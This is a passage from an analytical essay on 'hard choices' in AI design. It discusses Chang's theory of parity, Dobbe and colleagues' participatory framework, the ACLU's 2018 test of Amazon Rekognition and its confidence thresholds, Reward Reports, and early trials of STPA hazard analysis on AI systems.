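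Chang's own explanation is *parity*. She describes the difference in value between two options by whether it has a size and whether it favours one of them. If A is better than B, the difference has a size and favours A. If they are equal, it has neither. If they are on a par, it has a size but favours neither option. This can happen when two options are very different in quality but, as Chang puts it, in the same neighbourhood of value overall. Unlike equality, parity need not carry through a chain of comparisons. Pie with cream is on a par with sorbet, and sorbet is on a par with plain pie, yet pie with cream is better than plain pie.

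Chang thinks people can respond to parity by *committing* to an option. A student torn between law and philosophy can put her will behind the financial security of a legal career, which gives her a new reason to become a lawyer. She can also *drift* into law because it is the easiest path. Chang considers both responses rational, but believes that only commitment makes the student the author of her own reasons.

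Dobbe and colleagues applied parity to software development but defined it as a relation between values, whereas Chang compares particular options in a particular respect. The difference matters because options can be easy to rank even when they serve very different objectives, as Kangyu Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025). Speed and safety differ in kind, but nobody should hesitate to choose arriving slightly late over arriving on time with an even chance of killing a pedestrian. A critic who wants to show that developers face a hard choice therefore has to compare the actual designs, not just point out that two values conflict.

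### The heap of sand

Dobbe and colleagues traced disputes about safety to *vagueness*, which they explained with an ancient puzzle. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but if someone keeps removing grains, eventually there is no heap. Philosophers disagree about where the heap ends, and the 2021 article links three of their views to three ways of working on AI.

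| View of vagueness | Where the heap ends | Matching standard for AI | Feedback it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | At one exact grain, even if nobody knows which | Metanormativism: rules for acting well while unsure which values are right | Preference learning |
| Ontic incomparabilism | At no particular grain; even complete knowledge of the world would not justify one boundary | Value pluralism: no scheme can rank all human values | Refusal |
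| Semantic indeterminism | Wherever a community of speakers agrees | Fuzziness: different communities draw different lines | Equitable outcomes |

In *preference learning*, an approach to value alignment, a machine infers what people value from their choices. Dobbe and colleagues objected that some behaviour is too rare or ambiguous to learn from, and that collecting more data on it may require surveillance.

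The second row covers critics who think some technologies should not exist, including one who compared face recognition to plutonium. Refusal can stop a harmful system, but Dobbe and colleagues considered it an open question whether refusal without other kinds of feedback could lead to a more just society.

The third row covers fairness research, so the article criticises its authors' own research community as well as AI safety. Fairness tools are designed to measure and reduce differences between groups, and companies use the results to win trust. Dobbe and colleagues complained that this approach leaves designers or stakeholders to work out later what fairness requires, which is the main question. They found the same weakness in the European Union's 2021 proposal for a law on AI, which would have allowed some technical solutions to be developed "at the discretion of the provider". They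 wanted developers to use all three kinds of feedback, together with democratic dissent, throughout a system's life.

The classification is loose, and the labels are a poor guide to what anyone believes, because the same remark has served as an example of two opposing views. In their 2019 preprint, Dobbe and colleagues illustrated semantic indeterminism by quoting Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who bet that a "fundamental mathematical law" governs whom and what people care about. In 2021 they used the same quotation to illustrate epistemicism, which suits it better because an epistemicist expects to find a hidden law.

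Vagueness is also hard to reconcile with parity. A heap varies in one respect, its number of grains, whereas the two screening tools differ in two respects, and each tool is better in one of them. Chang herself thinks indeterminacy is an unpromising explanation of hard choices. If it were merely unsettled which option is better, she argues, people could rationally settle it however they liked, just as a builders' merchant may define a heap as half a tonne. Dobbe and colleagues call vagueness the "ultimate source" of the problem but also treat arbitrary trade-offs as a danger, which is inconsistent on Chang's theory.

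### Missing knowledge and missing standards

The article's most useful distinction, which doesn't depend on any theory of vagueness, is between *normative uncertainty* and *normative indeterminacy*. Dobbe and colleagues use the first term for cases where a machine has yet to learn something it needs in order to behave well, and the second for cases where people have no prior standard or consensus for it to learn. A household robot that doesn't know whether its owner wants old newspapers kept is uncertain, and it can watch or ask. But if a child-welfare agency has never decided how many innocent families it may investigate for each maltreated child it finds, a machine can't learn the standard by watching the agency's staff, because there isn't one yet.

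To see why more data may not help, it is useful to look at how preference learning works. In Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the usual model gives a person's probability of making a choice $c$ as

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the value the person expects from the choice, and $\beta$ measures how consistently they pick the better option. Suppose a machine observes officials make 100 decisions, choosing design A in 50 and design B in the other 50. It infers that the designs have equal value, and after 100,000 decisions with the same split, it is almost certain of this.

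But the officials may belong to two camps with strong, opposing views. They may all be indifferent, or they may all find the designs on a par and choose for reasons the machine can't detect. The record fits all three explanations. Wang makes a similar point about a traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona. She may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily or talked herself into preferring it, and her booking doesn't show which.

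Data can still help resolve some disputes. If a trial showed that design A found only 70 children, A would be worse than B on both counts and the choice would be easy. Some apparent conflicts of values may be disagreements about consequences, so it makes sense to collect the evidence first.

It is hard to tell in advance which kind of problem a developer faces. The small-improvement argument is of limited help because it shows parity only when the person choosing already knows everything relevant, which is harder with software than with desserts. A doctor who doesn't know which of two drugs works better will still be unsure if one becomes a penny cheaper, even though one drug may be better.

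Wang describes a real case in which researchers divided the work well between formulas and people. In the United States, sending a donated liver further from the donor's hospital gives sicker patients a better chance of receiving it, but longer transport is riskier for the organ. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies and recorded the deaths, regional differences and transport distances that each would produce. They could then discard any policy that was worse than another in some respect and better in none. Among the remaining policies, improving one outcome meant worsening another, so people had to choose, and the researchers left that decision to policymakers. Once the policymakers choose a policy, a formula can rank the patients each time a liver becomes available.

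### From one person to many

Chang writes about one person deciding how to live. Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that they reinterpret her ideas for groups whose members have different interests and unequal power, and they call the result inherently political.

A group can disagree about a choice that none of its members finds hard. Suppose that every child protection worker prefers design A, and every family that has been wrongly investigated prefers design B. The group faces a problem of *social choice*, the study of how to combine individual rankings into a collective decision. Combining rankings can be difficult even if each person has a complete ranking and considers no two designs on a par. For example, if three people rank three designs differently, one majority may prefer the first to the second, another the second to the third, and yet another the third to the first.

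Parity can persist in a group even without disagreement or uncertainty. Wang imagines a panel of ethics experts who agree about all the relevant values and are certain of their judgement. They could still agree that no single set of weights is correct.

Parity can even upset a decision that looks unanimous. It seems obvious that a design is better overall if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone else. The philosopher Brian Hedden shows that this rule leads in circles once options can be on a par. Here is an invented example with three designs for a hospital system:

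- For patients, design 1 is better than design 2, and design 3 is on a par with both.
- For nurses, design 2 is better than design 3, and design 1 is on a par with both.
- For doctors, design 3 is better than design 1, and design 2 is on a par with both.

The rule ranks design 1 above design 2, because design 1 is better for patients and not worse for anyone. For the same reason, the rule ranks design 2 above design 3, and design 3 above design 1. Hedden concludes that the rule is false. A safer version requires the design to be *at least as good* for everyone else, which is a stricter condition than not being worse. But that version doesn't rank these three designs. Consulting everybody may therefore not produce an answer, even when the groups have no opposing preferences.

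Chang's solution is harder to apply to public safety than her problem is. For Chang, a person makes a commitment alone, by an act of will. Nobody else has to recognise it, and the person may abandon it a moment later. She contrasts it with a promise, which depends on another person's response. Dobbe and colleagues define a commitment as a pledge that developers make to stakeholders, which Chang would call a promise. A promise is more useful for public safety, because families need something they can hold an agency to. But Chang's theory of how commitments create reasons then lends the article little support. The head of the agency might give herself a reason to choose design A by committing, in Chang's sense, to finding children, but that wouldn't give a wrongly investigated family any reason to accept her decision.

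Elizabeth Anderson's theory of democracy gives the article a better reason to involve those families. Dobbe and colleagues take from her the idea that dissent gives a government feedback that a law needs to be changed or rejected. This argument is about the use of power, so it would apply even if no two designs were ever on a par.

### Is value alignment epistemicist?

Dobbe and colleagues had good reason to associate value alignment with epistemicism. They quote the principles of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who wants machines to have the sole objective of realising human preferences. The machine begins uncertain about those preferences and learns about them mainly from human behaviour, so the approach assumes that the preferences exist to be learned.

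In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) makes a related objection to Russell, arguing that a rational person's preferences may not be fully formed until the moment of choice. He cites psychology research that suggests the same. Tan and colleagues, writing as alignment researchers, also say the field's dominant practice is to treat human values as preferences that a utility function can represent. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it cannot represent parity.

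Still, the label "epistemicism" is unfair to some of the people it covers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared a machine's reward function to a contract. No contract can foresee everything, so the parties rely on institutions such as courts to fill the gaps. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for social scientists to help with uncertainties about human reasoning, emotion and bias. In the introduction to their 2019 preprint, Dobbe and colleagues credited both pairs with recognising the limits of formal methods, but in the appendix they presented both as examples of epistemicism.

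The charge fits Irving and Askell's method fairly well, since they proposed asking people what they want and training models on the answers. It is less fair to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, whom Dobbe and colleagues criticized for wanting robots to replicate the surrounding social order. A court that fills a gap in a contract may be making a new rule, so someone who relies on courts needn't believe that the rule already existed.

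The label fits Peter Eckersley least. His 2018 paper on value alignment is subtitled "why your AGI (artificial general intelligence) should not have a utility function". He relied on theorems from population ethics showing that several attractive principles for ranking possible societies can't all be true. Tan and colleagues list his paper and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's among earlier work that questioned preference-based alignment.

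Engineers can also use a single score without believing that it captures what people value. Wang notes that a self-driving car's path-planning software combines safety, comfort and progress into one number. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios, and according to Wang, nobody claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgement. It would be more accurate to say that much of this work proceeds as if epistemicism were true than that engineers believe it. That is still a serious criticism, because the weights determine how much risk pedestrians bear, whatever the engineers believe.

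### Is there such a thing as parity?

Chang acknowledges in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that many philosophers, including John Broome, explain hard cases by indeterminacy. They think that "better" can be unclear at the edges, as "heap" is, and that hard cases therefore don't require a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

The small-improvement argument isn't enough to answer them, because it shows only that the three familiar relations fail to hold, which could also happen if the options were incomparable. Chang used the chaining argument to show that the options can still be compared. Mozart was clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor, so the two can be compared. Chang holds that making the sculptor slightly better in one respect can't make the pair incomparable. Enough of these small improvements would produce a sculptor as good as Michelangelo. So Michelangelo and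 Mozart can be compared too, although neither was more creative and they weren't equally creative.

This argument has a suspicious form, like that of the heap paradox. Each step looks as harmless as removing one grain from a heap, but a long series of such steps can lead to a false conclusion. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". *Parity and Comparability* objects instead that Chang's assumption about small changes begs the question. Someone who believes that comparability ends somewhere along the chain has no reason to grant that assumption.

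In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang sets out when she thinks a person may settle a choice by tossing a coin. The middle column adds what each explanation implies for a formula. For the critics of AI safety, the important question is how much would change if Chang were wrong.

| If a choice is hard because of | Is there one correct ranking for a formula to capture? | May a person toss a coin, according to Chang? |
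|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Yes, if people can find it | Yes |
| Indeterminacy | No | Yes |
| Incomparability | No | Yes |
| Parity | No | No |

The critics' claim that there is no correct formula to find holds unless every hard choice is hard only because of ignorance. Wang describes that view as a minority position among philosophers, though some defend it. The critics also claim that designers mustn't settle the matter arbitrarily. If they argue for this as Chang does, their argument depends on parity. Even then, Chang would let a designer drift into one option without deliberating.

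The critics have a simpler argument. A diner who tosses a coin to choose a dessert affects only their own meal, whereas an agency's coin toss would decide which families investigators visit. Those families have a claim to be heard whichever theory is correct, even if there is one right answer, as long as nobody can show what it is. Parity is most useful to the critics as a reply to people who hope that enough data will make such debates unnecessary.

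### Machines that notice hard choices

Later writers disagreed about how much of this a machine could handle. Goodman thought parity places a permanent limit on AI, because machine learning reduces everything to a single number. He rejected the ambition of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He also argued that rival definitions of fairness are on a par, so only people can commit to one. The conflict between the definitions proves that a court can't satisfy all of them at once, but it doesn't prove that they are on a par, because one may still be clearly better for that court.

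Chang accepts that machines will make decisions for people and wants the machines to recognise when a choice is hard. According to Wang, Chang proposes that a machine then stop and wait for a human. Chang told Cherwell (2026), an Oxford student newspaper, that recognising hard cases is a "necessary fix" for alignment. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) expect this to be especially difficult for robots, because a machine can't chain together comparisons of parity as it can comparisons of "better" and "equal".

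Wang has outlined a way to do it. Instead of using one score, the machine would use several with slightly different weights, each representing a reasonable point of view, and would treat a choice as hard if the scores disagreed. Applied to the invented screening tool, the method gives these results:

| Weight of one investigation | Design A | Design B | Design A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81 | 76 | 81.1 |
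| 0.03 | 63 | 68 | 63.3 |

A ranks higher on one score and B ranks higher on the other, so the machine reports a hard choice. A+ ranks above A on both scores, but the two scores still rank A+ and B in opposite orders. Together, these two simple formulas reproduce every step of the small-improvement argument, which no single score can do. Goodman's limit therefore applies to systems that use one number. Tan and colleagues mention several other mathematical tools, including utilities expressed as ranges.

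Wang hasn't tested whether the method would work in practice, and somebody still has to choose which weights to allow. If the agency allowed only weights between 0.01 and 0.015, design A would win every time and the machine would report an easy choice. The method replaces the political decision about a single weight with one about the range of weights, which outsiders may find harder to notice.

Language models can discuss a dilemma at length and call it hard, but Wang argues that they are predicting text, not weighing real options. Wang adds that no study has shown that they can tell a hard choice from a choice between equally good options. For safety, whether a model stops when it should matters more than whether it truly weighs its options.

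Stopping brings problems of its own. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system whose values conflict can apply hidden weights, break ties arbitrarily or ask a person each time, which is impractical for large numbers of decisions. Wang adds that a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous. In Tempe, Uber's software spent one of the last seconds before the crash waiting for an operator who wasn't watching the road. When a system has to act quickly, people must make the hard choices while they are designing it.

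Tan and colleagues, who work on alignment, come close to the critics' position. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. Wang objects that such standards can themselves produce hard choices. A rule telling the screening tool to protect both children and families would do this. An agency has time to refer those cases to a person, but that person will usually be an official, and the families harmed by a mistake will not be present.

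## What would developers do differently under the hard choices framework?

Those families could speak much earlier, while developers are still deciding what to build. In 2021 Dobbe and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure with four practices. Each practice requires developers to work through a dilemma with the people the system will affect, and they need a particular kind of judgement to do it well.

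| Practice | What developers do | Dilemma | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical specification | Agree what the system is for, whom it serves and who will run it | Inclusion or resolution: hear more people, or settle the requirements | Solidarity |
| Featurization | Choose what the model can represent | Leave out something that matters, or model something badly | Context discernment |
| Optimization | Train, tune and test the system | Verification or validation: check it against its specification, or check it in real use | Stewardship |
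| Integration | Put the system into use and oversee it | Exit or voice: let people leave, or give them a say | Public accountability |

The practices form a cycle with no fixed starting point, so developers who receive a complaint about a finished system can go back to asking what it is for. Dobbe and colleagues offered the framework as a way of thinking about such decisions and left the task of turning it into laws and design methods for later work.

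### Dissent as feedback

The procedure depends on people who object. Engineers use *feedback* to mean information about the results of an action that helps guide the next one. Dobbe and colleagues define *dissent* as deliberate feedback that is unlike anything the system has received before and that challenges the agreement behind its design. Objecting to software labelling people at all would be dissent, whereas correcting a wrong label on a photograph helps the software work as intended. Developers won't find such an objection in data they collected to improve the labels.

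The idea comes from Elizabeth Anderson's article *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006). Anderson follows the philosopher John Dewey in treating democracy as a kind of experiment, in which a government tries a policy, learns how it affects people and revises it. Her main example is community forestry in South Asia, where the village groups that managed forests often excluded women. Women gathered much of the firewood and knew things about the forest that the men didn't, so the groups made worse rules without them. Anderson values dissent partly because it supplies knowledge that the people in charge lack.

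The analogy with companies is imperfect because the people affected by a company's software usually cannot remove its managers the way voters can remove a government that ignores them.

### Twenty-eight members of Congress

In their 2019 version, Dobbe and colleagues illustrated the procedure with the dispute between the ACLU and Amazon over Rekognition. They dropped the case in 2021 and did not replace it, which is a pity because the framework is hard to judge without an example.

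The test was simple. According to Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, the ACLU used Rekognition to build a searchable database of 25,000 arrest photographs. It then searched the database for every member of Congress, at a total cost of $12.33. The software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members to people who had been arrested. People of colour made up only 20 per cent of Congress, so their large share of the false matches meant that the software got roughly one in ten of them wrong, compared with one in 25 of the other members. (Dobbe and colleagues wrote that the ACLU used the photographs to "train" Rekognition, but the ACLU only searched them, with the software that Amazon sold to everyone.)

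The two sides argued mainly about the *confidence threshold*, the lowest score at which the software reports a match. *About-Face*, an analysis by the American watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that with a higher threshold, the software wrongly matches fewer people but also misses more of the people the police are looking for. The score is specific to each system, so a score of 99 per cent doesn't mean that 99 matches in 100 are right.

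Amazon's position on the right threshold changed quickly. Most of this table comes from a timeline the ACLU (2018) published the day after its test.

| Date | Threshold | Who used or recommended it |
|---|---|---|
| Default in July 2018 | 80% | Amazon's own setting, which the ACLU left unchanged |
| June 2017 | 85% | Amazon and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, in a guide to searching arrest photographs |
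| 26 July 2018 | 95% | Amazon, in its first reply to the ACLU |
| 27 July 2018 | 99% | Amazon, in its second reply |
| Early 2019 | None | The Washington County sheriff's office, describing its own searches |

Amazon first replied that 80 per cent confidence is good enough for pictures of hot dogs and chairs but not for identifying people, as Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reported. The next day, Matt Wood, who ran Amazon's machine learning services, recommended 99 per cent for police work. In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, Wood (2018) added that police almost always use Rekognition to narrow a search before a person reviews the results. Amazon had also repeated the test at 99 per cent with 850,000 faces and found no false matches, according to an article reproduced by the CCTV User Group.

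The ACLU replied that Amazon had never asked how the ACLU planned to use the software, and that Amazon's website listed 80 per cent as the threshold for verifying users' identities by their faces. It also argued that a higher threshold would not remove the danger and might increase it, since police could use face recognition to follow protesters and immigration officers could use it to monitor immigrants.

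Amazon was right that the threshold matters, but so does the size of the database. Suppose each comparison with a stranger's photograph has the same small chance $q$ of producing a false match. A search of $N$ photographs then produces at least one false match with probability

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

The ACLU got 28 false matches in 535 searches of 25,000 photographs, which implies that $q$, the chance of a false match with any one photograph, was about one in 465,000. With the same threshold and 850,000 photographs, about 84 per cent of searches would produce a false match. This estimate is rough because real faces resemble one another to different degrees. Still, a police force that keeps the same threshold as its database grows will wrongly match more people.

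Amazon's second test was therefore impressive but small. Even with no errors in 535 searches, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as one in 180. A still from a shop's camera is also often of much lower quality than a politician's official portrait.

### What is the system for?

Amazon built Rekognition as a general tool for searching images, and police work was one of many possible uses. Under the framework, Amazon would have had to work with police forces and the people they search for to develop a separate specification for police work.

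*Solidarity*, the judgement that goes with this practice, means letting those people help decide the specification rather than simply accept it. Dobbe and colleagues also say that developers should settle in advance any open question that would prevent the system from working, and leave the others for affected people to decide in light of their own concerns.

In Washington County, an early question would have been which searches to allow. Deputies used Rekognition to try to identify dead bodies, unconscious suspects and people who wouldn't give their names, and they ran artists' sketches through it, according to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*. More than 150 officers made over a thousand searches in a year. The Daily Herald described a woman whom deputies handcuffed three months after her licence plate was flagged. She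 told them she had needed the gas to fix her car, which suggests they had the right person. Residents might welcome using the software to identify the dead but still object to using it for a small theft, however accurate it is.

Each group that joins the discussion makes it fairer but harder to finish. The people searched include everyone in the arrest photographs, some of whom were never convicted, and they have no obvious representative. Amazon could at least have started the discussion, because it knew who was likely to object. According to the ACLU, the sheriff's office warned Amazon in February 2017 that the ACLU might think the government was "getting in bed with big data". Snow wrote that the office still began using the software without any public debate.

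### What should the model know?

Rekognition compares faces and has no information about whether the person in an arrest photograph was ever convicted, or was in another state on the day of the crime. Adding such facts might spare some innocent people a visit from the police, but the police would have to link more records about everyone in the database. In the framework's terms, Amazon would have to choose between leaving out facts that matter and modelling people in ways they would reject.

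In the 2019 version, Dobbe and colleagues instead framed the dilemma as a choice between building fixed limits on use into Rekognition and letting the algorithm use whatever signals made it most accurate. They suggested that Amazon could respond to the ACLU by automating more of the decision, which might improve accuracy but would weaken human oversight, or by proposing a body to rule on which uses were legal and ethical.

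*Context discernment* means ruling out features that work technically but are wrong for the setting. For example, a sheriff might decide that a sketch reflects a witness's memory too loosely to use as a search image. People in the database might ask the county to remove photographs from cases that ended without a conviction.

At this stage, Dobbe and colleagues add that if dissent continues, "the option of not designing the system should be preserved". Without this option, participants who object to the whole system can only help choose its details. The ACLU wanted Congress to halt police use of face recognition, which no threshold would have achieved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly argues that face recognition is too dangerous in police hands even if it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World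 Harms*).

The 2019 version partly overlooks this. It describes the ACLU as claiming that police shouldn't use face recognition below a certain accuracy, which makes the dispute sound like a disagreement about where to set the threshold. By the end of July 2018, though, both sides thought 80 per cent was too low for police work. They disagreed about who was responsible for the default setting, and about whether police should have the software at all.

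### Did Amazon build it right?

Engineers usually say that *verification* checks whether they built the system right, and *validation* checks whether they built the right system. Kroll and colleagues follow this usage, but both versions of "Hard Choices" swap the two definitions.

The mistake hardly weakens the argument. In 2021 Dobbe and colleagues also described the terms in their usual sense, with verification as checking a system against its specification and validation as checking how it performs in its real setting. But a reader who relied on the reversed slogans could misread Amazon's second test. That test was verification, because it showed that the software produced no false matches under conditions Amazon had chosen. Under the reversed slogans, it would look like evidence that Amazon had built the right system for the police.

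To validate Rekognition for police work, Amazon would have needed to study how police used it. When Gizmodo asked the Washington County sheriff's office whether it followed the advice to use a 99 per cent threshold, the office said it did not set or use any threshold. POGO found that Amazon had helped the office develop this practice. A deputy received a ranked list of the closest faces, however poor the matches were, so if the culprit wasn't in the database, the list could contain only innocent people. Police who run identity parades are supposed to warn the witness that the culprit may not be there. POGO proposed a legal requirement for human review, limits on how far a match could count as evidence, and independent tests under field conditions, among other measures.

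A safe system needs both verification and validation. The 2019 version makes the dilemma clearer by describing it as how to divide a team's limited time between them. *Stewardship* means spending that time on whatever matters most to the people affected, even if it does little for the system's measured accuracy. For Amazon, this might have meant watching deputies work through their lists before testing on another few hundred thousand faces. The sheriff would have had to keep a record of mistaken leads, and people whom deputies questioned because of a match would have needed to know that software had suggested them.

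### Leaving and complaining

The last dilemma comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that dissatisfied customers can either leave or complain. Dobbe and colleagues want people to have both options. Under *public accountability*, anyone can leave, but enough people stay because they trust that somebody will listen.

In 2019, Dobbe and colleagues wrote mostly about the exit and voice of *users*. But the user of Rekognition is the sheriff, who can easily change suppliers or call Amazon. The 2021 version extends both rights to everyone affected, which is an improvement but much harder to put into practice.

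The 2021 version suggests that vulnerable groups might be able to opt out of a government-run face recognition system. Removing someone's photograph from the database would stop the software from matching a suspect to that person. But the software could still mistake the person, seen on a street camera, for someone who is still in the database, which is the kind of mistake Rekognition made with the members of Congress. To exempt people from live searches, the system would first have to recognise them. A police force could also hardly let everyone in its arrest photographs opt out, because guilty people would be the first to do so.

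Voice is more promising, but people have very unequal amounts of it. The ACLU reported that two of the wrongly matched members wrote to Amazon's chief executive to demand a meeting on the day it published its results. A person whose arrest photograph appears on a deputy's list may never find out. Dobbe and colleagues suggest, as one example of preserving voice, that a private contractor pass on a user agreement to everyone whose data the system will use. People would learn what is happening to them, but the agreement wouldn't give them any way to change it.

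### When a company ignores dissent

Amazon had already received many objections before the test. In June 2018, according to the ACLU, the company received a petition with over 150,000 signatures and letters from nearly 70 organisations and 19 groups of investors. Its own employees also wrote to ask it to stop selling Rekognition to the police, but it continued the sales for two years.

In June 2020, during nationwide protests against police violence, Amazon announced a one-year pause in sales to the police (ACLU, 2020). In May 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely (ACLU, 2021). The timing suggests that the protests and the publicity around them had more effect than the earlier letters, although Amazon may have had other reasons. The earlier campaign may also have helped by making a pause an obvious step to take.

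The pause did not end the disputes. In January 2024, the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Neither Amazon nor the department would say whether it involved face recognition. In November 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* relayed a Guardian report that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024. The leaked documents behind the report don't establish which thresholds the army used or whether people reviewed the matches, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. Amazon said it could not see its customers' work.

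That answer is a problem for the framework, which relies on developers learning from what happens after release. It also weakens the defence Wood made in January 2019, in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, that nobody had reported any police misuse in over two years. A company that can't see how its customers use a product can learn very little from a lack of reports.

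The case shows that the procedure has no stopping rule, so developers can't tell when they have consulted enough people or repeated the cycle enough times. The procedure also preserves the option not to build, but doesn't specify how much dissent should stop a project. If one objector is enough, almost nothing will get built, and if the developer decides, the option adds little to the power the developer already has.

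The second gap is that nobody has the job of bringing the parties together. Dobbe and colleagues write that this work can't fall to developers alone, but they don't name anyone else. Amazon had little commercial reason to invite the ACLU to a meeting about its sales to police, and a county sheriff has no authority over Amazon.

Finally, a company that ignores dissent faces no penalty within the framework. Dobbe and colleagues knew this, and concluded that success would require democratic oversight with "teeth". The framework therefore depends on laws it doesn't provide. In September 2026, members of Congress reintroduced one such law, a bill that would ban federal agencies from acquiring face recognition and other biometric surveillance systems, and make some grants to states conditional on similar bans (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). Senator Edward Markey,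 whom Rekognition wrongly matched in 2018, is one of the sponsors.

### The limits of participation

A company may invite everybody to take part in design without giving them any influence. Participatory design is a tradition in which workers help design the technology they will use, but Dobbe and colleagues admit that organisations increasingly co-opt it and strip it of its essence.

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make a product look legitimate. They also pointed out that many people already participate in machine learning without any say in it, for example when they label images to prove to a website that they are human. They distinguished among this kind of work, consultation, and participation that aims at justice, which requires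 lasting relationships and trust.

Fernando Delgado, Stephen Yang and colleagues reviewed published work on actual projects and interviewed researchers for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They found that most projects consulted people on limited questions and few shared control over larger ones, such as whether to build a system at all. Amazon could have consulted people in the same limited way, by setting up a panel of residents to discuss thresholds, following its advice and claiming public support, without discussing the ACLU's main demand.

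Participation may still be useful despite these findings. A panel of residents might well have asked how deputies used the ranked lists, and a good answer could have prevented wrongful stops. The findings suggest judging any consultation by what participants could have changed and whether they could have said no.

### Reward Reports

Gilbert later tried to turn this kind of deliberation into a document that developers could maintain. With Sarah Dean, Nathan Lambert and other colleagues, he proposed *Reward Reports* in two 2022 papers, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* and *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, the second of which appeared at the AIES conference in 2023. The name comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to increase a score called the reward, but Gilbert and his colleagues intended the reports for any system that developers keep updating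 after release.

In a Reward Report, developers explain what the system is meant to optimise and why they chose that goal. They also describe how they will evaluate the system, what would make them review it, and which people and organisations can influence it. Older forms of documentation usually describe a model or dataset at one moment, but developers update a Reward Report whenever they change the system. They record each change in a log, so readers can compare what the developers expected with what happened.

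Such a log would have been useful in the Rekognition dispute. Amazon would have had to explain in June 2017 why a threshold of 85 per cent was suitable for searching arrest photographs, and a year later, what it had learned that justified 99. The sheriff's office would also have needed its own report, because it was running searches without a threshold.

Gilbert and his colleagues wrote sample Reward Reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, a film recommendation service and a simulated traffic controller. The samples show that the format can accommodate very different systems. They are weaker evidence of how companies would use it, since a company reporting on its own product has more to hide than an academic does. There is also little public sign that companies have adopted the format. Kroll and colleagues' complaint about unvalidated safety paperwork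 applies here too, although a Reward Report covers institutions as well as the model. A useful trial would follow several teams that keep these reports and count how often an outsider's objection leads them to change or abandon a system.

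## Have system safety methods been tried on AI, and with what result?

Since 2022, researchers have tried STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards, on at least five AI systems: a risk score for prescription drug misuse, face recognition for the police, an image generator, an infection alarm for premature babies, and an insulin pump that learns what dose to give. They listed the losses they wanted to prevent, mapped who or what controls each part of the system, and asked how each decision could become dangerous.

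The five analyses are good evidence that people can use the method on AI, but weak evidence that it helps them find hazards they would otherwise miss. None of them tested whether it reduces harm.

The same few researchers did most of this work. Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University led an interview study and two case-study papers, one with Dobbe. Joshua Kroll and Andrew Smart, who later wrote "Unsafe at any AUC" with two colleagues, helped with the interviews, and each co-wrote one of the case-study papers. So most of the people judging how well system safety had worked already favoured it.

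### First impressions in the industry

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining STPA, using the example of a new surgical technique, and another five explaining Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, using the example of a car tyre. Participants then discussed each method for about ten minutes and imagined using it on a system they had assessed before.

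Most of the practitioners wanted more structure than they had. They did not share a definition of risk, and one product manager said that sociologists look for harms while engineers look for failures. They liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what those people could lose. An ethics analyst called it "a really sound structure", and a research scientist thought it would help show how a model fits into a larger decision.

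Participants were less sure that their employers would use it. Another product manager thought both methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would have to hire a new type of person. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and a hazard analysis can delay a launch. Several participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before investing in learning it. Failure mode analysis seemed easier to adopt because many had already used something similar.

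Other doubts would remain even if companies were willing to take more time. An analyst has to decide where a system ends and what it is for, and participants didn't see how to do this for a language model with thousands of possible uses. They also thought that a diagram of control and feedback would misrepresent some social relationships. Rismani and colleagues added that a company can't use either method to determine whether a technology is good for society. Analysing software that predicts people's gender from their faces might make it slightly safer, but would not address the objection that this judgement shouldn't be automated at all.

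The participants had a five-minute introduction to a method that engineers study for weeks, and none of them was a safety engineer. Their answers show that the idea appealed to them and where they expected resistance. An earlier, smaller interview study was less encouraging. Nikolas Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

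### Five systems on paper

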